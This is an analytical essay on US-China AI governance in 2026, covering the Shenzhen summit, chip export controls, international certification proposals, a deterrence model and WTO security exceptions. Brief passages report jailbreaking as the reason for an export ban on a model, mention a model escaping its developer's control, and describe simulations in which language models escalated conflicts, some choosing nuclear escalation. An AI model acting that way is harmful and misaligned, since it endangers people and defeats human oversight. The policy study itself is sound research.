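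Existing military channels have not always worked. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but set no date, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

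### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Officials were already discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit in October, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this speech and Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

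Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne reports that he ranked this agreement among the trip's main achievements.

China's official account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. That phrase is broad enough to cover military decisions, so the account does not contradict Bessent's. But a government that wanted to hold China to Bessent's version would have no Chinese text to cite. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence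 on nuclear weapons.

The wording would be hard to apply even if China confirmed it. Neither side has defined "major military action" or said how much a person must do to count as involved. For example, an officer who approves a thousand targets in an hour is involved in some sense. In Geneva that same month, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it apparently prefers a loose bilateral understanding to a treaty on a similar subject.

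BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. This is weak evidence of an agreement, since the Chinese account mentions none. The article also reported Trump as saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without an announcement. Both governments did announce the Board of Trade's work, and the exact dates of its first two meetings are publicly known.

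The two governments also disagreed about how far either should seek an advantage. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September that a fair relationship meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to China Daily's *Visit charts path to more stability in ties* (2026). Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If each government cares about relative gains, safety talks can continue only while neither expects them to change who is ahead.

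### One chip, many rules

American policy on AI chips has moved back and forth between security and commerce. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of chips above set limits on how fast they could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by cutting one chip's data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the slower version in China. A year later the department changed the limits to cover the slower chip, and Nvidia then designed the H20 chip to fit under the new ones. Exact limits are easy to check, but they also make it easier for sellers to design chips that fall just below them.

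In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. In July it reversed course, and Lutnick said the sales were part of the bargain over rare-earth magnets. A month later Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the Chinese sales. In December Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The rules that followed in January 2026 required independent testing and capped shipments to China at half the volume the seller supplied to American customers.

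Paying the US Treasury a quarter of the price of an H200 does not reduce the sale's security externality, meaning any help the chip would give the Chinese army. The policy makes more sense if the administration thought the military benefit was small, or hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

China seems to have feared that dependence. Its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Both governments therefore saw a security problem in the same commercial sale, the United States because of what China could do with the chips and China because the United States could stop supplying them. Permitting sales also gives the United States little leverage if China does not want the chips.

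Chinese developers could also rent American chips abroad. A company in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's best chips and sell computing time to a developer in Beijing without any chip entering China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this trade. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the department's rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected that losing all its foreign computing power would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more.

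Violations of the remote-access rule will probably take longer to detect than violations of a ban on shipping chips, because renting computing time sends nothing across a border for customs officers to find. Data centre operators will have to know who their customers are, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary in a third country.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, and the agricultural working group met four days later. Neither government seems to have treated the rule as a reason to abandon the truce. A few weeks is too short a time to judge, but soybean trade can evidently continue while one side tightens its controls on chips.

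### A model as an export

Export law can also cover finished models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The US government soon used the same legal powers to apply export controls to a commercial AI subscription. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society. Anthropic had launched the model for general use that same month. The government feared that foreign adversaries and others might jailbreak it, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos, which Anthropic had held back in April.

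The order applied by nationality, so it covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. This is hard to reconcile with Gowa's argument that trade with an ally strengthens one's own side. One possible explanation is that the benefits of a model are harder to keep among allies than those of most goods, so it matters less whether the buyer is an ally. An engineer in an allied country who finds a jailbreak can publish it within minutes, and a rival can use it the same day.

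The order may have had a drawback that the chip rules do not. Asia Society suggests that the order gave foreign companies and governments a reason to consider Chinese open-source models, which no American order can take away from them. If it led allied customers to switch to Chinese developers, it would strengthen China, which it was meant to restrain.

### The channels compared

The table sets out what the two governments had promised each other by early December 2026:

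| | What it specifies | Numbers | Deadline | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ECONOMIC** | | | | |
| **Farm purchases** | Soybeans and other farm goods | 25 million tons of soybeans; $17 billion of other goods | Yearly targets for soybeans | Customs and shipping records |
| **Tariff cuts** | "Non-sensitive goods", not yet final | About $30 billion each way | None, though leaders meet in December | Published tariffs and import bills |
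| **Rare earths** | Shipments at "appropriate levels" | None public | Truce ends 10 January 2027 | Trade data, but no agreed standard |
| **SECURITY** | | | | |
| **AI dialogue** | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | None | Next exchange due in November 2026 | Announcements of meetings |
| **AI incident channel** | Warnings of AI incidents | No threshold for reporting | None | None |
| **Military crisis memorandum** | Communication and prevention | None public | "As soon as possible" | Publication of a signed text |
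| **Human involvement in major military action** | Bessent's account only | None | None | None |

Most of the economic promises are easier to check than the security ones, as Jervis and Lipson would expect. A missed soybean purchase appears in trade records within weeks, and American farmers complain about it. If an army let AI choose and launch a major attack, foreign governments might never learn how the decision was made. This comparison is fairer than the one between GATT and the nuclear talks because the same rivals made both kinds of promise in the same months.

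The comparison is still between soybeans and AI. No agreement between the two countries specifies which AI chips, models or services each must let the other buy. The United States has decided on its own when to offer or withdraw that access and what to charge for it, though in 2025 it bargained over a single chip as part of a wider deal. All the joint commitments that deal directly with AI concern security, although trade officials negotiated the recent ones. On the simplest reading of the thesis, those commitments should have been economic instead.

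The theory can explain this by the payoffs. The security commitments require so little that a government would lose almost nothing if the other side broke them, while access to the best chips could help a rival's army for years. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to offer after the fact, because nobody measured the payoffs before the governments made their choices. The two countries have not yet tried to agree on a real limit, such as a cap on military computing power. If they tried and failed because neither could verify it, the explanation would be more convincing.

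Future bargains over chips will depend on Congress as well as on the two presidents. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. If it writes a limit into law, American negotiators will find it harder to offer to relax it in return for rare earths or a promise from China about AI safety.

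## Can trade rules and market access carry limits on AI?

Market access can probably persuade states that need foreign chips and customers to limit commercial AI. It is much less likely to limit military AI or secret government projects. So far the United States has rationed its chips mainly by how far it trusts the buyer's government. The Biden administration's short-lived diffusion rule, which covered exports of chips and model weights, would have sorted all countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under two other proposals, a country could gain access by regulating AI well and lose it by regulating badly.

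### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Governments would first agree on minimum safety standards, with help from companies and outside experts. Each member would write the standards into law and have a national regulator enforce them. The organisation would then examine the law and the regulator, and certify the country if both were good enough. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

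Trager and colleagues sketched three licences to show what the standards might require. A developer would need one before training or releasing a model that takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train. The developer itself would need a second, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, and could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. A developer that wanted to train a model in secret would therefore need a data centre operator willing to break the law too.

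The most original part of the scheme is its enforcement. Sanctions usually suffer from free-riding, because each country would rather let the others give up their trade with the offender. Under the stronger version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate, so a member that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own access. Offenders would be excluded by default unless governments acted together to prevent it. But Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a large market left, because the remaining members would then have less to lose by leaving too.

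National regulators would also protect secrets, because foreign inspectors would not need to examine the best American or Chinese models and so would have fewer chances to learn how they work. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but the organisation would have to rely on a regulator whose own government might want to shield a leading company.

Some secrets would still weaken a limit on computing power. If a new method let developers train a model with a tenth of the computation, some models that used to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would fall below it. The organisation could lower the limit only if it knew about the method, and the country that discovered it might prefer to keep it secret.

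### Did exclusion change anyone's conduct?

Trager and colleagues modelled their scheme on civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration, however, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related policies, so airlines from a country with poor oversight can lose access to several of the world's largest markets. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail.

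The proposal's evidence that such regimes work is thin. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but aircraft, navigation and weather forecasts also improved greatly in those 75 years. The American programme for barring airlines began only in 1992, so it cannot explain the earlier gains.

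The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, and the ban was still in force ten years later, when an ICAO audit led to an international effort to improve Kyrgyzstan's safety oversight. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and ICAO later declared a significant safety concern resolved. A decade of exclusion from European airports had evidently not been enough to fix the country's oversight, because the government also needed people who knew how to run a regulator.

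The evidence from finance is better. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They caution that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so a country might pass the required laws without catching many more criminals. In a more direct study of the lists' effect in 2019, the political scientist Julia Morse found that banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that this pressure significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

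Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties on trade and finance did much better. This may be partly because trade is easier to regulate than war or human rights, as Lipson thought, in which case trade treaties would succeed more often however they were enforced.

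AI is harder to stop at a border than an airliner, which has to land. A company can send a model across the internet, or use one to design a product and export only the product. A customs officer inspecting a washing machine cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design its motor, so importing countries would have to depend on company records and audits. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones.

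### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, proposed a similar bargain based on that hardware. Members would regulate the most capable models within their borders and share the benefits of AI with other members, especially poorer ones. They would also coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the rules. A member that broke its promises would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe thought the United States and its allies could carry out this threat because they contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

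The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953, which proposed spreading civilian nuclear technology while limiting its military use. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they can obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five do not have to open their weapons plants to inspectors.

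Most countries have kept this bargain, though reactors were seldom their only reason. West Germany and Japan, for example, also had American military protection. In some failures, the reward helped a government build a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined in 1985 and had a weapons programme by the time it withdrew in 2003.

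O'Keefe saw the same danger in sharing AI, since a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Online access to a model is a safer reward because the supplier can switch it off. But governments that worry about depending on foreigners will want the chips and weights because they could keep using them after leaving, which is also why sharing them is risky.

The superpowers made the nuclear bargain despite their rivalry. As AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out, they competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while signing arms control agreements. But both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, and Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests coincide as well on AI. Cutting off a country's chips also does far more harm to people who have broken no rule than cutting off its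 highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software.

### How much restraint access can buy

A simple model shows when losing market access would deter a government from cheating. Suppose the government looks N years ahead and weighs each year equally. It gains g in every year that it has access. If it secretly breaks the rules, it also gains b once, in the first year. At the end of each year, the other members have a probability d of discovering the cheating, and if they do, they end the government's access for good.

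An honest government earns gN. A cheat has access in the first year for certain, in the second with probability 1 − d, in the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. Adding these up gives its expected years of access:

[1 − (1 − d)^N]/d

Cheating therefore costs the government g for each of the N years that it can expect to lose. It will comply if

b ≤ g × (N − [1 − (1 − d)^N]/d)

The table gives the largest one-off gain that the threat can deter, measured in years of market access:

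| Yearly chance of discovery | Looks 5 years ahead | Looks 10 years ahead | Looks 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| **10%** | 0.9 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| **20%** | 1.6 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| **50%** | 3.1 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

If a country gains $4 billion a year from market access, looks ten years ahead and has a 10 per cent chance each year of being caught cheating, it will comply as long as cheating brings no more than about $14 billion. Letting its companies skip safety tests is unlikely to be worth that much. If the government looks only five years ahead, perhaps because it expects to lose power, that threshold drops to $3.6 billion.

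Better inspection can raise these figures to $36 billion at most. That is the value of the nine years of access the country would lose if the other members were certain to discover the cheating in the first year. A government that valued a secret military programme at $100 billion would go ahead despite that loss, though inspectors could still tell its rivals about the programme.

The threat also weakens if the country can buy elsewhere. If other suppliers could replace 60 per cent of what it lost, the $14 billion would fall to $5.6 billion. This is why O'Keefe warned that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined. If the country also thought the members had only an even chance of carrying out their threat, the $5.6 billion would halve to $2.8 billion. That doubt is why Trager and colleagues' rule on automatic enforcement matters.

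### Trade law puts security first

An excluded country could complain to the WTO. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions they propose would probably survive, because trade law allows measures that are necessary to protect life or health and are not disguised protectionism. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim against the damage to trade, and ask whether the measure worked and whether a milder one was reasonably available. International standards would help the defence. But trade law also contains a much broader exception, which any member could use to restrict trade with a country that had followed every rule.

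Article XXI(b) of GATT, the security exception, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, to arms and other supplies for a military establishment, or to a "war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" seem to leave the decision to the member, and for decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review it.

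In April 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether it could review a government's claim that security justified a trade restriction. Ukraine had complained about Russia's restrictions on road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that it alone could decide what its security required, and the United States, which joined the case as a third party, also denied that the panel could review such a claim. According to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a 2020 note in the American Journal of International Law, the panel disagreed with both. It held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, and that ordinary political or economic differences do not count as one. A government may generally define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be a plausible way to protect them.

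Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. Under the ruling, a government can't justify restrictions merely by invoking security, but one that has a real enemy needs to show little more. The journal's note also warns that a broad reading of the clause on military supplies could cover much of ordinary trade, because an army needs so many goods. Advanced AI chips would fit that clause more easily than most products.

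In 2018 the United States, citing national security, put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, including imports from its allies. On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding no war or emergency in international relations that could justify the tariffs. USTR (2022), the office of the US Trade Representative, replied the same day that it would not let WTO panels decide what American security required, and that the tariffs would stay.

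The United States then appealed, which put the cases on hold indefinitely because the Appellate Body had no members, as the law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The countries that had brought the cases therefore could not enforce the rulings. China had meanwhile retaliated with its own tariffs without waiting for a ruling, and in August 2023 a panel found that these also broke WTO rules, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

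China's case against the American chip controls, known as DS615, has produced even less. China asked for consultations, the first stage of a dispute, in December 2022. The following February, the American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), agreed that Taiwan could join the talks because of its large semiconductor industry, but repeated that the WTO could not review questions of national security. The case was still at the consultation stage in early 2025. A Chinese victory would probably change little, because the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. It appealed a panel report in another case that China had won, on American tax credits, in February 2026, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

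The security exception makes it easier to punish a country that breaks an AI agreement, since the others can cut off its chip supply without much fear of a binding ruling against them. But it also means that a country that accepts costly limits on its AI industry cannot count on trade law to protect the access it was promised in return.

### When access becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explained why a country might fear such a promise even from a friendly institution. International finance and communications tend to run through a few central hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut a rival off (the chokepoint effect). Bodies that governments and companies built to make business cheaper have become "sites of control" in this way. When the United States renewed its sanctions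 on Iran in 2018, for example, it could punish foreign firms that had no American offices, largely because of its central place in the financial network.

A certification scheme for AI would create both kinds of power. The machines and factories behind advanced chips are already a chokepoint. Trager and colleagues also suggested an international register of who owns specialised AI hardware. It would help inspectors notice a missing shipment of chips, but it would be just as useful to an intelligence agency mapping another country's data centres.

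Withdrawing access for unrelated reasons makes it a weaker reward for restraint, because good behaviour then does less to protect a country's access. In the earlier example, suppose that an honest country also runs a 10 per cent risk each year of losing access over something else, such as a quarrel over tariffs. It can expect 6.5 years of access in ten, while a cheat, which runs both risks, can expect 4.6. Cheating now reduces a country's expected access by 1.9 years instead of 3.5, so the largest gain from cheating that the threat of losing access can deter falls from about $14 billion to less than $8 billion.

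Cutting off a country's supply of a product also gives it more reason to find other suppliers, and threatening to withhold the product has little effect once its government has decided to do without it. Farrell and Newman's example is ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that the United States cut off from American parts in 2018. They think the decision pushed the Chinese government to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips and build up its own manufacturers. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips is consistent with that.

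Most countries are not in China's position, however. Farrell and Newman observe that chokepoints do not work in markets such as oil, where buyers can choose among many sellers. The market for the best AI chips is much more concentrated. Few governments could afford to build an alternative, and many want to join the American supply network. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Israel had bombed a target in Qatar's capital only four months earlier. This is good evidence that governments value access, though not that they would accept expensive safety rules to keep it.

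Exclusion is therefore most likely to work on small and middle-sized states that cannot supply themselves. It works better for chips than for models, because a country outside the scheme can download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best closed ones. It would also work better if members used it only against countries that broke the AI rules, and gave an accused country a hearing before a body that the United States did not control. Washington would probably not agree to that, given its response to the steel rulings.

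### What trade can reach

The table applies the model to five matters that an AI agreement might cover. The ratings are judgements.

| Matter | Gain from cheating | Chance of discovery | Can market access secure restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product safety** | Small: lower costs for companies | High once the product is on sale | Yes, in most cases |
| **Testing before release** | Moderate: earlier releases | Moderate if importers can repeat the tests | Often |
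| **Incident reports** | Moderate: less embarrassment and fewer lost sales | Low to moderate | Partly |
| **Military use** | Potentially very large | Low | No |
| **Secret state projects** | Potentially very large | Low | No |

Trade rules are best suited to product safety. The importing country can examine what it buys, and a seller that cheats saves some money but gains no military advantage. The importer can also repeat another country's tests if the developer gives it enough access to the model. Developers often have a commercial reason to give that access, since one recognised test is cheaper than a different one in every market.

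Incident reports are more awkward, because a government that reports a serious failure draws attention to its weak regulation. If the other members respond by suspending its certificate, the next government with a failure to report will keep quiet. Aviation reduces this problem by separating investigation from blame. Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. An AI scheme could likewise punish concealment rather than the incident itself. But AI incidents can be easier to hide than plane crashes. A model that briefly escapes its developer's control may leave evidence only on the developer's own computers.

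Both proposals mostly leave out military AI. Trager and colleagues limit theirs to civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They think arms control will take longer and should not delay civilian rules. O'Keefe's scheme works best when private companies do most of the development, and O'Keefe expected governments to resist rules on their own projects more than rules on their companies.

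A certifying body would have trouble even finding out what rules a government applies to its army. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey for this reason.

Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, governments could also evade it. If a regulator's limits became inconvenient, a government could take over a company's most advanced project and remove it from the scheme by declaring it a matter of national security. The country could keep its certificate because its other laboratories would still meet the standards. It could then go on importing advanced chips and divert some of them to the secret project, much as India used its Canadian reactor.

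## Can shared danger make security cooperation on AI possible?

The threat of losing access to foreign chips and customers will not stop a government that values a secret military project highly enough. But an AI catastrophe would hurt the cheating government as well as everyone else, without any other country having to punish it. A government that fears such a catastrophe may therefore limit its own AI projects even if it distrusts its rival. Whether it does depends on how much its restraint would reduce the danger, and on whether its rival also fears a catastrophe.

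### Common interests and common aversions

*Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) describes two situations that lead states to create institutions. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, states want to reach an outcome that each has a reason to abandon. In a dilemma of common aversions, they want to avoid a particular outcome and have more than one way to do so. For example, two drivers who reach a crossroads at the same moment both want to avoid a crash. Either could wait for the other, but each would rather go first.

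Arms limits need monitoring, but right-of-way rules largely enforce themselves because a driver who ignores one may crash. Similarly, pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language speak English, and none of them could gain by secretly refusing.

Rivals could agree on how to avoid an AI catastrophe without inspectors if the problem were like avoiding a crash at a crossroads. But Stein noted that the game of Chicken, another dilemma of common aversions, is harder. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Both want to avoid a crash, but each does best by driving straight on while the other swerves. If they agreed that both would swerve, each would be tempted to break the agreement, so both would need assurances.

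### How a catastrophe changes the payoffs

Take the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let defection mean racing to build more powerful AI without agreed precautions. Suppose that racing could cause a catastrophe that costs each state 30, whichever of them is responsible. If one state races, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so each state expects to lose 3. If both race, the chance is 12 per cent and each expects to lose 3.6. The table subtracts these losses, and does the same for risks of 5 and 10 per cent:

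| | No catastrophe | 10% with one racer, 12% with two | 5% with one racer, 10% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T (race alone)** | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **R (both hold back)** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **P (both race)** | 1 | −2.6 | −2 |
| **S (hold back alone)** | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

With risks of 10 and 12 per cent, racing alone earns 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Neither state wants to cheat a partner that is holding back, so an agreement needs no threat of punishment. But if the other state races anyway, joining in is slightly better than holding back, because most of the danger is already there. In a single round, each state will therefore hold back only if it is at least about 29 per cent confident that the other will too. In a single round of the original game, no amount of confidence would have been enough.

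Stein thought states in this position need no institution if each knows the other also prefers mutual restraint. He accepted that some governments want formal assurances anyway, and gave extradition treaties as an example. With AI, governments are far from sure what their rivals prefer, so assurances would be valuable.

Risks of 5 and 10 per cent turn the game into Chicken. Racing alone now earns 3.5, so a state is tempted to cheat a partner that holds back. But mutual racing is now the worst outcome, so a state that is certain its rival will race does better to hold back. A government can therefore win by convincing its rival that it will never stop, but if both try this, they both race and each gets −2.

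Two thresholds determine which game the states are playing. With a loss of 30, a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone if a single racer creates a risk of more than 6.7 per cent. If its rival races, the state prefers to hold back when a second racer would add more than 3.3 percentage points to the risk.

| | Second racer adds less than 3.3 points | Second racer adds more than 3.3 points |
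|---|---|---|
| **One racer brings less than 6.7%** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| **One racer brings more than 6.7%** | Restraint is stable if each trusts the other | Holding back is best whatever the other does |

A shared danger that is too small leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma in place. If the loss from catastrophe were 10 instead of 30, both thresholds would triple, to 20 per cent and 10 points. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, and experts disagree widely about them.

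### Do both governments believe in the danger?

The payoffs change only for a government that believes the risk is real. Suppose one government accepts the figures of 10 and 12 per cent, while its rival thinks the risks are a tenth as large. The rival then values racing alone at 4.7 and still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it races. The first government expects this and races too, although it believes it will get −2.6 instead of the 3 that mutual restraint would have brought.

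In a game of Chicken, a government that fears the catastrophe will give way to one that seems not to, so each has a reason to play down its fears in public. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone. Given that incentive, either leader could be stating his real view or bargaining.

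A close call can settle such doubts. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that American-Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The following year, the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks China's leaders lack any comparable experience. He overstates the earlier failure, since both superpowers had signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, though neither had much to give up there.

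Governments find it easiest to agree about dangers from third parties. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees preventing misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. McGuire, who distrusts the Chinese government's motives, agrees that both countries have an interest in stopping the release of models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Neither government would gain from such an attack on the other, because the disease could spread to its own people.

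Even this common interest conflicts with commercial interests. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, including terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that China would see pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to weaken its AI industry. They add that the United States also encourages open models. The two governments could therefore agree about bioterrorism and still disagree about which models their companies may release.

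### Which safety research could rivals share?

Rivals have sometimes helped each other avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

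Bucknall and colleagues looked for AI safety research with the same advantage. They asked whether cooperation could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. The table summarises their assessment of four areas:

| Area | Example | What a rival might learn or gain | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data centre security; a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Lower |
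| **Protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident | Little, if both sides already know the contents; a chance to write standards that favour its companies | Lower |
| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster | Computing power and software for its own projects; a chance to plant flaws | Higher |
| **Evaluations** | Testing a model's hacking ability | Ways to get better performance from its own models; sensitive information about cyber operations | Higher |

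These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits. A protocol may be easy to share because each side learns almost nothing new from it.

Research on verification looks more valuable, because inspectors still lack methods that every expert would accept. Scientists from both countries could develop those methods before their governments decided whether to sign anything. If they worked in the open and offered rewards for finding flaws, neither side could easily hide a way to cheat. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty limiting the size of such explosions, signed in 1974, entered into force in 1990. The measurements helped bring this about, as did better relations between the superpowers.

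Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. To find the worst a model can do, testers look for ways to make it perform better. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A hard test also gives a rival a target. Rivals could more safely share tests for false or biased answers, but those tests have much less to do with catastrophe.

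Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, nonetheless considers methods of testing for dangerous abilities among the most valuable things the two countries could discuss. Where sharing the details would be too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing only general approaches to testing. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The principle is sensible, but researchers can rarely measure either effect so precisely.

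### Rules for conduct

Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating conduct instead of capabilities, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest. To monitor a rule against using AI to attack hospitals, for example, other governments would need to observe the attacks but not inspect the software. Vaynman and Volpe concede that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

That delay is tolerable if each violation does limited harm and the victim can retaliate. It is much less tolerable for the catastrophe in the example, which causes a loss of 30 and might leave nobody able to respond. Conduct rules are therefore better suited to repeated cyberattacks than to the escape of a dangerous model.

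The United States and China have already tried to limit hacking by agreement. In 2015 each promised not to steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen, but the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement still allowed spying for national security, so a hacked company had to show why the hackers wanted its files as well as who they were.

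Rules about AI in military decisions may have a better chance if neither army wants to hand those decisions to AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models acted as military or diplomatic leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results. These simulations are weak evidence of how an army would use AI in a real crisis, but they show why both governments might want people to make such decisions.

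The 2024 promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control fits this pattern. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only case, because neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military capability. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting would count against McGuire's view if China confirmed that it had accepted human involvement in other major military decisions.

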